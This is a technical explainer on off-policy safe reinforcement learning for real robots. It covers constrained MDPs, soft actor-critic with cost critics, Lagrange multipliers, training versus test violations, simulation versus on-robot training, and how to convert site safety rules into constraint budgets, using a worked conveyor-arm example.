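# Off-policy safe reinforcement learning for real robots: training under constraints and judging readiness for hazardous sites

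## The control problem and how off-policy learning works

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. The software tries an action, records a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate measure of harm and a limit on it. Its off-policy form learns from stored experience, including experience collected by older versions of the controller. This could save a lot of practice on a physical robot, which is slow and expensive and gives the robot more chances to hit something.

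Suppose a robot arm lifts parts from a bench and drops them onto a moving conveyor. Its owner wants it to work quickly, but the fastest swing passes close to the conveyor's steel frame, which the arm must not hit.

Suppose the controller reads the arm's joint angles and speeds and the position of the next part twenty times a second. These readings make up the *state*. The controller then outputs an *action*, here a target speed for each joint. The theory assumes that the state includes everything about the past that affects what happens next, but this is often untrue on real hardware. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) worked with the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot whose delays and foot contacts made a single reading insufficient, so they built the state from the current and past five observations and actions.

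After each action the software records two numbers. The *reward* is one point for each part that lands on the belt. The *cost* is 1 if the arm is within 2 cm of the frame, and 0 otherwise. A touch and a near miss therefore get the same cost, which a designer might well want to change. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) also uses yes-or-no costs for manipulation tasks on real arms, and limits the discounted probability of a violation over a fixed number of future steps. An *episode* is one run of the task, which for the arm lasts a minute, or 1,200 steps. Training changes the *policy*, the rule that turns states into actions, which is usually a neural network.

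### The constrained problem

The standard model for all this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, the reward r, the cost c, a discount factor γ just below 1, and a safety budget d. The problem is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d .$$

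In words: earn as much reward as possible, on average, among the policies whose average total cost stays within the budget.

The discount factor in this formula shrinks later events, so with γ = 0.99 an unsafe step five seconds ahead counts for only 0.37. An engineer is more likely to think in plain totals, such as six unsafe steps per episode. If those six steps are spread evenly over the episode's 1,200, the discounted total is about 0.5, so comparing a discounted prediction with a limit of 6 would permit twelve times as many unsafe steps as intended. The formula also averages over episodes, which can hide a severe failure. Ninety-nine clean episodes and one in which the arm spends 600 steps against the frame also average six unsafe steps per episode, which is one reason for using other kinds of constraint.

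*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) gives two reasons to keep cost separate from reward instead of subtracting a fixed penalty for every near miss. First, nobody can tell before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the policy will be unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot arm may never move. Second, a fixed penalty doesn't keep the robot within its limit during training, even if the finished policy turns out well. A cost budget at least lets the designer state the requirement in units that a safety engineer can understand.

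### What happens to one near-collision

Suppose 10,000 steps into training, the arm's elbow swings to within 1 cm of the frame. The software logs the state s, the action a, the reward r, the cost c = 1 and the next state s′.

An on-policy method, such as the widely used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gathers a batch of steps with the current policy, estimates which actions turned out better or worse than usual, and shifts the policy accordingly. Our near-collision makes the fast swing a little less likely, and the method then discards it with the rest of the batch. It does this because each update averages over what the current policy does, and after the update the batch describes an older policy. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the common on-policy algorithms therefore need new samples for nearly every update.

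An off-policy method writes the same record into a *replay buffer*, a store that may hold a million steps. At each training step, the software draws a random batch of records from the buffer and learns from them. If it draws 256 records for each step of robot time over a run of 160,000 steps, it reuses the near-collision about 700 times on average, even though the arm came close to the frame only once.

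A recorded step can be reused because it is a fact about the arm and the frame. The action taken in that state led to the next state, s′, at the recorded cost, whichever policy chose it. Everything after that step does go out of date, since a newer policy would have behaved differently from s′ onwards. Off-policy algorithms therefore keep the recorded step and replace the rest with a prediction.

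### Critics, targets and the actor

The running example is soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic* for continuous actions such as joint speeds. SAC trains a policy network, called the *actor*, to choose actions and other networks, called *critics*, to make predictions. A reward critic Q_r(s, a) predicts the discounted reward the robot will receive if it takes action a in state s and then follows the current policy. The safe version adds a cost critic Q_c(s, a), which predicts the discounted cost in the same way.

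To train the critics, the software draws a record and samples the action a′ that the current policy would take at s′. It then computes a target for each kind of critic:

$$y_r = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{i=1,2}\bar Q_{r,i}(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'|s')\Big], \qquad y_c = c + \gamma\,\bar Q_c(s',a').$$

These are *temporal-difference* targets, which combine one step of measured experience with a prediction of what follows. Training adjusts each critic to reduce the squared difference between its output and its target. The bars mark slowly updated copies of the critics, which keep the target from shifting with every adjustment. SAC uses two reward critics and takes the lower value, because a policy trained to maximize a critic's predictions will otherwise learn to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates. The α term rewards randomness in the policy's choices, so the robot keeps trying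 different actions.

In the near-collision example, the policy early in training tends to stay near the frame after such a swing, and the cost critic predicts 0.8 from s′ onwards. The target is therefore 1 + 0.99 × 0.8, or about 1.79. Weeks later, the policy pulls away at once and the critic predicts only 0.1 from s′, so the same record gives a target of about 1.10, which reflects the policy's current behaviour. Once the critic predicts a high cost for the swing, the records of the moments before it also get high targets, as long as the current policy would still make that swing.

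The actor update comes next. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\;a\sim\pi}\Big[\alpha\log\pi(a|s) - \min_{i=1,2} Q_{r,i}(s,a) + \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)\Big],$$

where 𝒟 is the replay buffer and λ sets how heavily predicted cost counts. This is the form that Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, give for SAC-Lag, the plain constrained version of SAC, which has two reward critics and a single cost critic. The update takes only the state from each record. The software samples a fresh action there, works out from the critics how a slight change in that action would alter predicted reward and cost, and adjusts the policy to suit.

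So the arm can give up a dangerous swing without performing it again. It can also adopt a swing that no robot has tried, based only on a prediction. If the cost critic is wrong about that swing, the arm may act unsafely.

Reusing data has shortened training on real robots. Haarnoja and colleagues trained the Minitaur robot to walk from scratch in about 160,000 steps, or roughly two hours of robot time. They also trained a three-fingered hand to turn a valve in 3 hours when the software received the valve's position directly. Earlier work with PPO took 7.4 hours on the same task.

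### The price of harm

It remains to choose λ, the Lagrange multiplier. Primal-dual methods learn it alongside the policy by solving

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_r(s,a) - \lambda\,(Q_c(s,a) - d)\big].$$

Training alternates between improving the policy under the current λ and adjusting λ by a small amount proportional to predicted cost minus budget. The multiplier therefore rises while the arm's predicted cost is over budget and falls while it is under, but never below zero. It sets how heavily predicted cost counts against predicted reward. At λ = 2, a swing that adds one unit of predicted cost is worth making only if it adds more than two units of predicted reward.

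If the highest-reward policy is already within the cost limit d, λ settles at zero and the constraint has no effect. Otherwise the policy settles at the limit, because staying below it would mean giving up reward. A plant manager who sets d at six unsafe steps per episode should therefore expect about six. The value of λ also depends entirely on the cost critic. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward critic is still useful if it only ranks actions correctly, whereas λ is updated by comparing predicted cost with a fixed limit, so a small error near that limit can move λ in the wrong direction.

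Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, applied this method to a physical Minitaur robot. Their constraint limited the torso's tilt to 15 degrees in pitch and 30 degrees in roll. A safety critic predicted how well future states would respect those limits, and a multiplier weighted its output in the actor update. The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in 1.5 hours, at about 60,000 steps per direction. Ha and colleagues attribute this speed to updating the policy at every step on the robot, and report that the constraint's effect was to greatly reduce falls.

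Simulation allows a more direct comparison of the two families. Liu and colleagues ran several methods on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with built-in costs, giving each method the same number of steps and a cost limit of 25 per episode. On a navigation task, SAC-Lag's finished policies averaged a reward of 20.6 at a cost of 21.3. Two on-policy methods, CPO and CUP, reached rewards of 7.1 and 9.9 at costs of 19.4 and 18.5. They might have caught up with a longer run, since their curves were still rising on several tasks. On a running task with a speed limit, SAC-Lag's average cost was 195, nearly eight times the cost limit, against 30 for CPO and 18 for CUP. Plain off-policy learning gets more out of each step but can't be relied on to stay within the cost limit.

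### Two costs to watch

Those figures describe only finished policies, but with a physical arm, much of the damage would occur during learning. *Training cost* is the cost incurred while collecting data, and *test cost* is the cost the finished policy incurs during evaluation. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting both, with training cost measured as the average cost over the whole of training.

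For an off-policy learner, the cost incurred during training can differ widely from the cost measured at evaluation, because the policy that explores is usually not the one being evaluated. During training, SAC samples actions at random around a mean. At evaluation it uses the mean itself, which Haarnoja and colleagues found generally raises the return. Suppose the arm's mean swing clears the frame by 3 cm, exploration typically shifts that clearance by about 1 cm either way, and any clearance below 2 cm incurs a cost. Roughly one exploratory swing in six then breaks the limit, while the evaluated arm records no cost.

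Some methods widen the gap on purpose. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ORAC, which uses a separate exploration policy that favours actions whose reward might be high and whose cost might be low, given how much the critics disagree. This helps the learner escape overly cautious solutions. But the cost estimate will sometimes be too low, and the robot will discover the error by taking the action.

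*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) measured both costs in a driving simulator. The task was an unprotected left turn at a junction without traffic lights, followed by a lane change. Each method trained for 512,000 steps and then drove 2,000 test episodes. In the table, CPPO-PID is an on-policy method, CAL is Wu and colleagues' method, and COX-Q is Li and colleagues' own.

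| Method | Collisions in 2,000 test episodes | Unsafe events during training |
|---|---|---|
| CPPO-PID (on-policy) | 183 | 4,969 |
| SAC-Lag | 33 | 1,755 |
| CAL | 23 | 739 |
| ORAC variant | 18 | 3,589 |
| COX-Q | 12 | 1,123 |

Li and colleagues trained each method only once, so the difference between 18 and 23 collisions in testing means little. Someone choosing on test scores alone would have picked the ORAC variant, even though it had nearly five times as many unsafe events as CAL during training.

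Li and colleagues write that on-policy methods naturally apply the budget to both data collection and testing, since the same policy does both. This is true by definition, but in this experiment the on-policy method had the most collisions at test and the most unsafe events in training. Using one policy for both makes clear which policy's cost is being measured, but it does not ensure that the cost is low.

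### What "deployable" means

A controller needs more than a low test cost in simulation before a factory can use it. Here, "deployable" means that the controller runs on the machine, meets its limits there, and can be shown to meet them.

Whether a policy can run on the robot depends partly on sensors and timing. The conveyor arm's network must produce each command within a twentieth of a second, from readings that the arm will still have after the researchers leave. In the Minitaur work, Haarnoja and colleagues used a motion-capture system to measure forward speed for the reward, but the policy received only motor angles and body orientation from onboard sensors, so it could walk without the cameras.

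Checking whether the robot meets its limits on site means counting unsafe steps beside the real frame while the real belt is moving. The training objective does not guarantee that it will meet them. Standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee that constraints are satisfied during training or after deployment, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that constrained methods generally lack a guarantee throughout learning too. Its method provides one that holds with high probability if training starts from a safe policy. The paper also reports running simulator-trained policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training.

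Showing that a robot arm is safe is a separate job from making it safe. An arm might be safe and still have no record that would persuade the person who has to stand next to it. That person needs to know which limit the engineers tested, on which machine and for how many hours, and what the arm did when it came close to that limit.

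## Deciding whether to train on the robot itself

The damage a robot does while learning depends on both how many steps it takes and how often those steps are unsafe. The usual argument for off-policy learning on a real robot considers only the number of steps. Simulators get some of the physics wrong, so part of the learning has to happen on the machine, where training is slow, wears out hardware, and can break something if a step is unsafe. Off-policy methods reuse their data and so need fewer steps, which should let them finish sooner and cause less damage. This holds for many tasks, but a method that takes fewer steps can still cause more damage if more of them are unsafe.

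### What simulators get wrong

How much a simulator misses depends on the task. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three real machines, and notes that simulators are more accurate for walking than for tasks with a lot of contact or with camera images of complex scenes. One machine was a remote-controlled race car that had to park as fast as possible. The car drifts, and tyre friction is hard to model.

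An engineer can measure the steel frame once and place it in the simulator to the millimetre. It is much harder to model how a greasy part slips in the gripper when the conveyor arm accelerates. So the arm can learn to avoid the frame in simulation and may need real practice mainly at gripping, which is fairly safe.

A designer can also compensate for an inaccurate simulator by randomly varying its friction, masses and delays, so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions that may include the real ones. This technique, *domain randomisation*, covers only the conditions the designer thought to vary. Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) argue in *A Walk in the Park* that it is hard to foresee every situation a robot will meet, and that a policy trained in simulation may fail in situations too different from those it trained on.

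### How many hours the robot would run

At 20 decisions a second without a break, 1 million steps take about 14 hours, 10 million take about 139 hours, and 100 million take about 58 days.

These are realistic run lengths. *OmniSafe* (2023), which presents a software library for safe reinforcement learning, evaluated on-policy methods after 10 million steps and most off-policy methods after 1 million. On the conveyor arm, that would mean nearly six days of continuous motion for on-policy methods and about 14 hours for most off-policy ones. The library's benchmark page, *Off-Policy Algorithms*, reports off-policy runs of 3 million steps (42 hours) on a humanoid that had probably not learned to run by 1 million, and on four highly random tasks where the critics needed more data.

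The developers picked these run lengths in advance and did not stop each method at the same level of performance, so the tenfold gap doesn't measure efficiency. The gap is still consistent with what As and colleagues write, that reusing data often improves sample efficiency by an order of magnitude.

A session on a real robot also takes longer than the robot's motion. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a session in which an operator supervised 200 attempts at routing a cable. The session took about 5.2 hours but produced only 104 minutes of recorded motion, because the recordings leave out resets, object placement and the operator's pauses. At that ratio, the arm's 14 hours of motion would take 42 hours to supervise, a full working week for the operator.

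A reduction in training steps can also overstate the time saved on the robot, which depends on physical interaction. *WorldSample* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supplements real practice with synthetic experience from a learned video model. Compared with a standard method on the same arm, it needed 59% fewer training steps but only 23% less physical interaction.

Practice on a real robot takes time, and Xue and colleagues list hardware wear and unsafe contact among its other drawbacks. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, add that a failure can leave the robot unable to continue until someone steps in.

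### Multiplying by the violation rate

If a run takes N steps and an average fraction p of them are unsafe, the total number of unsafe steps is

$$V = N\,p .$$

The conveyor arm's budget of six unsafe steps in a 1,200-step episode makes p equal to 0.005, or 5 in every 1,000. Here are three imaginary learners that all end up equally good at the task:

| Learner | Steps | Robot time | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Total unsafe steps |
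|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, on budget | 10 million | 139 hours | 5 | 50,000 |
| Off-policy, on budget | 1 million | 14 hours | 5 | 5,000 |
| Off-policy, over budget | 1 million | 14 hours | 60 | 60,000 |

The third learner takes more unsafe steps in 14 hours than the first does in 139. In general, a method that needs a tenth as many steps as another can violate the limit up to ten times as often per step before its total violations exceed the other's. If it needs a third as many steps, it can violate the limit up to three times as often.

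Off-policy methods can lose that margin by violating constraints more often per step. On the running task described earlier, Liu and colleagues' SAC-Lag policies finished at nearly eight times the cost limit. If the violation rate was the same during training, SAC-Lag would cause slightly fewer violations than an on-policy method that stayed exactly at the limit but needed ten times as many steps. If the on-policy method needed only three times as many steps, SAC-Lag would cause more than twice as many violations. But off-policy methods do not always violate constraints more often per step, as Li and colleagues' driving results showed.

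OmniSafe also reports mixed results for six constrained off-policy methods, each run on ten tasks with a cost limit of 25. Of the 60 average costs, which were measured in testing rather than training, 19 ended above the limit. SAC-Lag exceeded it on only one task, while a SAC variant that adjusts the multiplier by a different rule averaged 92 on a hopping robot.

*Safer Reinforcement Learning by Going Off-Policy* (Kuznetsov, 2024) argues that off-policy methods should incur fewer safety penalties because they need fewer samples. It tests six modern off-policy algorithms on 30 simulated tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. At the same level of performance, they had better safety metrics than their on-policy competitors. Equal performance is the right basis for this comparison because someone who needs a working robot will train it until it works, however many steps that takes. The finding supports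 off-policy learning as a default, but the method runs far over its limit on some tasks, and an engineer can't tell from this finding whether a particular task is one of them.

These totals don't measure damage, because a near miss counts as much as a collision. If one unsafe step in 1,000 were a collision, the three learners in the table would hit the frame 50, 5 and 60 times. The engineer would still need to know how hard each hit was to estimate the damage.

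### What real robots have needed

Off-policy learning can be slow. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) taught robot arms to pick objects out of a bin using a camera. Seven arms made 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, or about 800 robot-hours. The team ruled out on-policy learning because it would have required a new and equally varied set of grasps after every policy update. With off-policy learning, each experiment could reuse the data from the one before.

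A policy trained only on the stored grasps picked up unfamiliar objects 87% of the time. After another 28,000 grasps, which the arms made with the latest policy while training continued, the rate rose to 96%. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the new attempts corrected cases where the critic had overestimated the value of an action. A cost critic can similarly underestimate cost, which is a reason to collect some fresh data even when the buffer is full. A missed grasp in a bin does little harm, and the team left the robots unattended at night and at weekends, but for an arm next to a steel frame, the correction might come from a collision.

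Four years later, Smith and colleagues trained an A1, a four-legged robot with twelve motors, to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes. It needed fewer than 20,000 steps, an eighth of what the simpler Minitaur had needed in 2018. They used SAC but updated the critics 20 times for every step on the robot, and added standard techniques to keep the networks from overfitting to such heavily reused data. In simulation, SAC with 20 updates per step but without those techniques needed roughly 30,000 steps. They also confined each joint to a narrow range around the standing pose, because the simulated robot made no progress without that restriction.

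The A1 repeated the result on a mattress, a foot of bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. It fell over as it learned, and after ten minutes it was taking large steps but had not learned to balance. The researchers covered the hard indoor floor with foam tiles, and a separate learned policy got the robot back on its feet. In an early version, the reward measured forward speed relative to the robot's own body. Falling headfirst therefore counted as moving forward quickly, and the robot learned to dive onto its head. N was very small in this experiment but p was not, and the experiment was acceptable because a fall onto foam does little damage.

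Robot arms now need similar amounts of training, at least for narrow tasks. Ankile and colleagues compared several systems by how much the starting position varied and how long training took. SERL and HIL-SERL train an arm from a few demonstrations, and HIL-SERL also uses human corrections. ConRFT fine-tunes a large pretrained model, and RL-100 combines learning from recorded data with further practice on the robot.

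| System and task | Variation at the start | Demonstrations | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERL, circuit-board insertion | Arm position, 10 × 10 cm | 20 | 20 minutes |
| HIL-SERL, cable clipping | Object within 4 cm, 10° | 20 | 1.25 hours |
| ConRFT, wheel insertion | Object within 2 cm, no rotation | 30 | 1 hour |
| RL-100, unscrewing | Object within a 12.5 cm circle | 31 | 8 hours |
| RL-100, box folding | Object within 75 × 55 cm | 200 | 15.3 hours |
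| Mulligan, nut threading | Nut within 25 × 46 cm at any angle; peg also moves | 100 | 1.2 hours of recorded practice, plus 4.6 hours of testing |

Ankile and colleagues warn against ranking the systems on these figures. SERL varied the arm's starting position but kept the object in place, which is an easier kind of variation. RL-100's box-folding demonstrations mostly started with the box nearly aligned, so the stated area exaggerates how much the starts varied. The definition of training time also differs between systems, and Mulligan's figure would be roughly three times higher if it measured wall-clock time.

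A simulated experiment in the same paper shows why the starting range matters. The task was to place a square nut on a peg using RLPD, an off-policy method that draws half of each training batch from demonstrations. RLPD succeeded 84% of the time when the nut started within an area of 0.5 by 11.5 cm and the peg stayed still. It never succeeded when the nut could start anywhere in an area of 23 by 51 cm and the peg moved too. With human corrections, the success rates were 94% and 2%. Ankile and colleagues' method, which retrains between rounds of supervised practice and starts many of the new attempts where the policy last failed, reached 86% on the wide version. A claim such as "one hour on the robot" may therefore apply only to an object that starts within a few centimetres of the same place.

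The comparison covers demonstrations, corrections, practice and hours, but not collisions. It helps an engineer estimate N for a new task but gives no estimate of p.

### Training in thousands of simulated robots

Many walking robots learn entirely in simulation. A graphics processor runs thousands of copies of the robot at once, PPO updates one shared policy using data from all of them, and engineers then load the finished policy onto the real robot. PPO needs a lot of new data, but this hardly matters when the simulator can generate it so easily.

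Smith and colleagues cite an ANYmal, a larger four-legged robot, that learned to walk from 80 hours of simulated experience generated in 20 minutes. They also cite another group's A1, trained on 1.2 billion steps, about four and a half months of experience, which a suitable simulator can produce in a day. Smith and colleagues' own A1 also took 20 minutes, but it trained in the real world and kept falling over. When the simulator is good enough, training in it with PPO causes no real violations.

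SAC could in principle train in the same simulators and then keep learning on the robot, but for years it did worse than PPO in simulation. One cause, according to As and colleagues, is that popular versions of SAC make one update each time all the simulated robots take a step, whether that step adds ten new records or a thousand. With thousands of robots, SAC barely learns from its data, so As and colleagues increased the number of updates along with the number of robots, until more updates stopped helping.

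In May 2026 Sabatini, Li and Hutter, in *Bridging the Gap*, released a version called RSL-RL-SAC that fixes three other problems.

SAC picks a random value for each joint and squeezes it into the range set in the simulator, which was often wrong. In some simulated tasks the range is far wider than walking requires, so the untrained robot flails, and in others it is too narrow for the robot to walk. Sabatini and colleagues calculate the range from each joint's own limits. They also start with little randomness, which keeps the first actions close to the standing pose.

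SAC also mistook timeouts for failures. Simulated episodes stop after a fixed time, purely for convenience. If a robot is still walking when the clock runs out, it has not failed, but a careless implementation assigns it no future reward, just as if it had fallen. PPO can correct for this with a single estimate of the robot's prospects at that moment, because it uses the data immediately. In a replay buffer, that estimate would go out of date. RSL-RL-SAC instead stores the last observation before the reset, s̃′, and recalculates the target at each use:

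$$y = r + \gamma\, m\, V(\tilde s'), \qquad m = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{after a fall}\\ 1 & \text{after a timeout or an ordinary step.}\end{cases}$$

V is the critics' current estimate of future reward, including the bonus for randomness. A cost critic needs the same correction for timeouts, or it will learn that costs stop when an episode reaches its time limit.

The third problem was that information about rewards reached earlier actions too slowly. On rough ground, a badly placed foot may cause a fall several time steps later, and a one-step target carries information about the fall back only one time step at a time. RSL-RL-SAC adds up five recorded rewards before relying on a prediction of later ones.

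With these changes, SAC matched PPO on five four-legged robots and beat it on two humanoids, using reward functions that other researchers had designed for PPO. All tests were in simulation. Each run used 8,192 simulated robots, with 24 steps per robot in each of 800 rounds, for a total of 157 million steps, or 36 days of experience at 50 steps a second. PPO had the same budget, so this result does not show that SAC needs less data. SAC also took longer to train, partly because it made 200 updates per round compared with PPO's 20, and its results varied more between runs.

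A team can now train with SAC in simulation and continue with the same algorithm on the robot. However, As and colleagues found that a policy from simulation may get worse when training resumes on the robot. The critics learned from simulated physics, so they overestimate the value of some actions on the real robot. The policy then chooses those actions and reaches states where the critics are even less accurate. This could make an initially safe policy unsafe.

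### When each route is the better choice

Training on the robot reduces the total number of unsafe steps if it prevents more of them later than it causes now:

$$N\,p_{\text{train}} \;<\; M\,\big(p_{\text{sim}} - p_{\text{robot}}\big).$$

Here M is the number of steps the robot will run after training, p_sim is the simulator-trained policy's violation rate on the real robot, and p_robot is the rate after further training on the robot.

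The conveyor arm takes 576,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. Suppose the policy from simulation is unsafe on one step in 1,000, and further training on the robot would halve that rate but cause 5,000 unsafe steps. The training would then prevent 288 unsafe steps per shift, and during the eighteenth shift the total prevented would exceed the 5,000 it caused. If the policy from simulation is unsafe on only one step in 100,000, the same training would prevent about three per shift and take more than 1,700 shifts to make up for those it caused. The engineer can estimate p_sim before this training by running the simulator-trained policy slowly with a person at the stop button.

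This calculation gives a violation during training the same weight as one during deployment. Violations during training usually do less harm, because engineers can pad the surroundings, limit the arm's speed and keep people away. They may not be able to do any of that at a hazardous site, so it is a poor place for the robot to begin learning.

PPO in parallel simulation is the better choice when the simulator models the important physics well and a real failure would be expensive, as with a heavy legged robot walking on rigid ground. Off-policy learning on the robot makes more sense when the result depends on friction, contact or camera images, and when failures cost little and the robot can restart without much help. It also helps if the task always starts in nearly the same way. If the robot can learn most of the task in simulation, SAC can start training there and finish on the robot,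 as long as the team checks for the early decline that As and colleagues describe.

The conveyor arm could sensibly learn the swing past the frame in simulation and then practise gripping on the real hardware, with a foam copy of the frame where the steel one will go. The software would still record a cost whenever the arm came within 2 cm of the copy, but a collision would only dent the foam.

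## Turning a safety requirement into a constraint

The arm learns to avoid only what its software records as a cost, whether the frame is foam or steel. Before training, the engineer must decide which events count, whether worse events count for more, over what period to total them, and how large the total may be. A poor choice can produce a policy that stays within its limit but still wrecks the frame.

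### Choosing what to count

Collisions are what the owner cares about, but a careful arm rarely collides, so a cost for collisions alone leaves the cost critic with few examples to learn from. The yes-or-no cost for coming within 2 cm supplies many more, and grading it by clearance separates near misses from contact:

$$c_t = \max\big(0,\; 1 - x_t/2\big),$$

where x_t is the clearance in centimetres. The cost is 0 at 2 cm, 0.5 at 1 cm and 1 at contact. A light touch and a full-speed blow still both score 1, so a designer who cares about force has to measure it and add it to the cost.

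The humanoid and drone experiments in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* show a practical reason to use a graded cost. Training directly on whether a whole episode stayed safe tended to stall, possibly because that signal is sparse. The experiments instead used a cost that also rises as the robot nears the edge of the safe region.

The period a constraint should cover depends on the hazard. In *Constraints as Rewards*, Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) taught a six-wheeled robot with telescopic legs to stand up. They constrained its pose only at the last step, because the intermediate poses don't matter. The constraint against the body touching the floor covered the whole episode. To prevent dangerous leg swings, they ended the episode as soon as a hip joint turned faster than 2 radians per second.

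### Four forms of limit

Let C be the total cost of an episode, without discounting. The most common constraint limits its average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d .$$

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven formulations. It explains that this one is popular because it has the same structure as the reward objective, so critics and Lagrange multipliers work with little change.

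Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst fraction q of episodes:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big(\nu + \tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\Big) \le d_q .$$

The best ν is the total that only a fraction q of episodes exceed, and the second term adds the average excess among those episodes. Anyone copying a risk level from a paper should check how it is defined, because *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) uses α for 1 − q in one formula and for q in another.

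The next form ignores how long a violation lasts and limits the probability that an episode contains one at all:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(c_t > \xi \text{ at any step } t\big) \le \delta .$$

The strictest form allows no violation at any step:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi\big(c_t \le \xi\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t .$$

For the conveyor arm, let ξ be 0.5, so a violation means coming within 1 cm of the frame. The table applies all four limits to four hypothetical policies.

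| Behaviour over 100 episodes | Average total (limit 6) | Average of worst 5% (limit 20) | Episodes with a violation (limit 2%) | No violation at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean in 99, pressed against the frame for 600 steps in the hundredth | 6, passes | 120, fails | 1%, passes | Fails |
| At 0.5 cm for 4 steps in every episode | 3, passes | 3, passes | 100%, fails | Fails |
| At 1.2 cm for 75 steps in every episode | 30, fails | 30, fails | 0%, passes | Passes |
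| Touches the frame for 1 step in one episode | 0.01, passes | 0.2, passes | 1%, passes | Fails |

The first policy violates only the CVaR and every-step limits. A policy with rare enough disasters can still meet a CVaR limit, because the average over the worst 5% of episodes is at most 20 times the overall average. If the same disaster happened once in 10,000 episodes, the CVaR would be 1.2 and the policy would pass.

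CVaR is also harder to estimate than an average. Kim and Oh assume that total costs follow a bell curve, so they can calculate CVaR from the mean and the spread. For the first policy, this gives a CVaR of 165 for the worst 1% of episodes, but the true figure is 600.

The third policy never comes within 1 cm of the frame but spends a lot of time close to it. That might not matter for a steel frame, but it would if the cost measured motor heating or wear, because many individually acceptable steps can add up to damage.

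Wachi and colleagues give an inequality that connects two of the forms:

$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{any violation}) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of violating steps}] .$$

An engineer who wants at most a 2% chance of a violation per episode can therefore limit the average number of violating steps to 0.02 per episode. This limit is sufficient but can be very strict. The first policy has only a 1% chance of a violation, yet it fails the limit because it averages six violating steps per episode. If the software ends every episode at its first violation, the chance of a violation equals the average number of violating steps, because no episode can contain more than one.

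The first three forms also average over starting conditions. Suppose one part in a hundred arrives jammed near the frame, and the arm hits the frame every time it reaches for a jammed part. The violation rate is 1%, within the limit, but an operator would call this a predictable fault. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the cost limit to hold separately from each starting state, except where no policy could meet it. In the paper's example, a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, so it is certain to hit an obstacle 30 metres away. An every-step limit is also impossible to meet from such a state, so the arm can obey one only if it stays out of states from which it cannot stop in time.

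### From one contact per shift to a budget

Suppose the site allows one hard contact per 8-hour shift. The arm takes 576,000 steps in that time. With episodes of 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, a shift holds 576 episodes. If each hard contact costs 1, however many steps it lasts, the budget is

$$d = \frac{1}{576} \approx 0.0017 \text{ contacts per episode.}$$

This treats the site's rule as an average. If contacts happen independently at that rate, about 26% of shifts will contain two or more. To reduce that share to 1%, the arm would have to average about 0.15 contacts per shift, which lowers d to 0.00026. A simpler way to enforce a limit of one contact in every shift is to stop the arm after its first contact and leave it off until the next shift. Wachi and colleagues describe the general version, in which the software subtracts each cost from the remaining budget and allows no step whose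 cost exceeds what is left.

The cost critic predicts a discounted total, so the budget needs discounting as well. If contacts are equally likely at every step and γ is 0.99, the conversion is

$$d_\gamma = \frac{d}{1000}\sum_{t=0}^{999}\gamma^t \;\approx\; \frac{0.0017}{1000}\times\frac{1}{1-0.99} \;\approx\; 0.00017 .$$

The experiments in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (2023) use the same rule, multiplying the target cost per step by 1/(1 − γ). A target of 0.025 becomes a discounted limit of 2.5, which corresponds to an undiscounted total of 25 over 1,000 steps. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many tasks state their limit as an undiscounted total.

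The conversion fails if contacts cluster late in the episode. Discounted to the first step, a contact in the last ten seconds counts for only about 0.00014 on average. An arm that hit the frame once in the last ten seconds of every episode would make 576 contacts per shift and still meet the discounted budget. Averaging the critic's predictions over states from the whole episode largely avoids this problem, because some of those states come just before the contact.

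*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a formula for how much discounting can weaken a limit measured from the start of an episode. If the limit would keep the chance of a violation below δ without discounting, then with discounting it guarantees only κδ, where for 1,000 steps

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{t=0}^{999}\gamma^{-t} .$$

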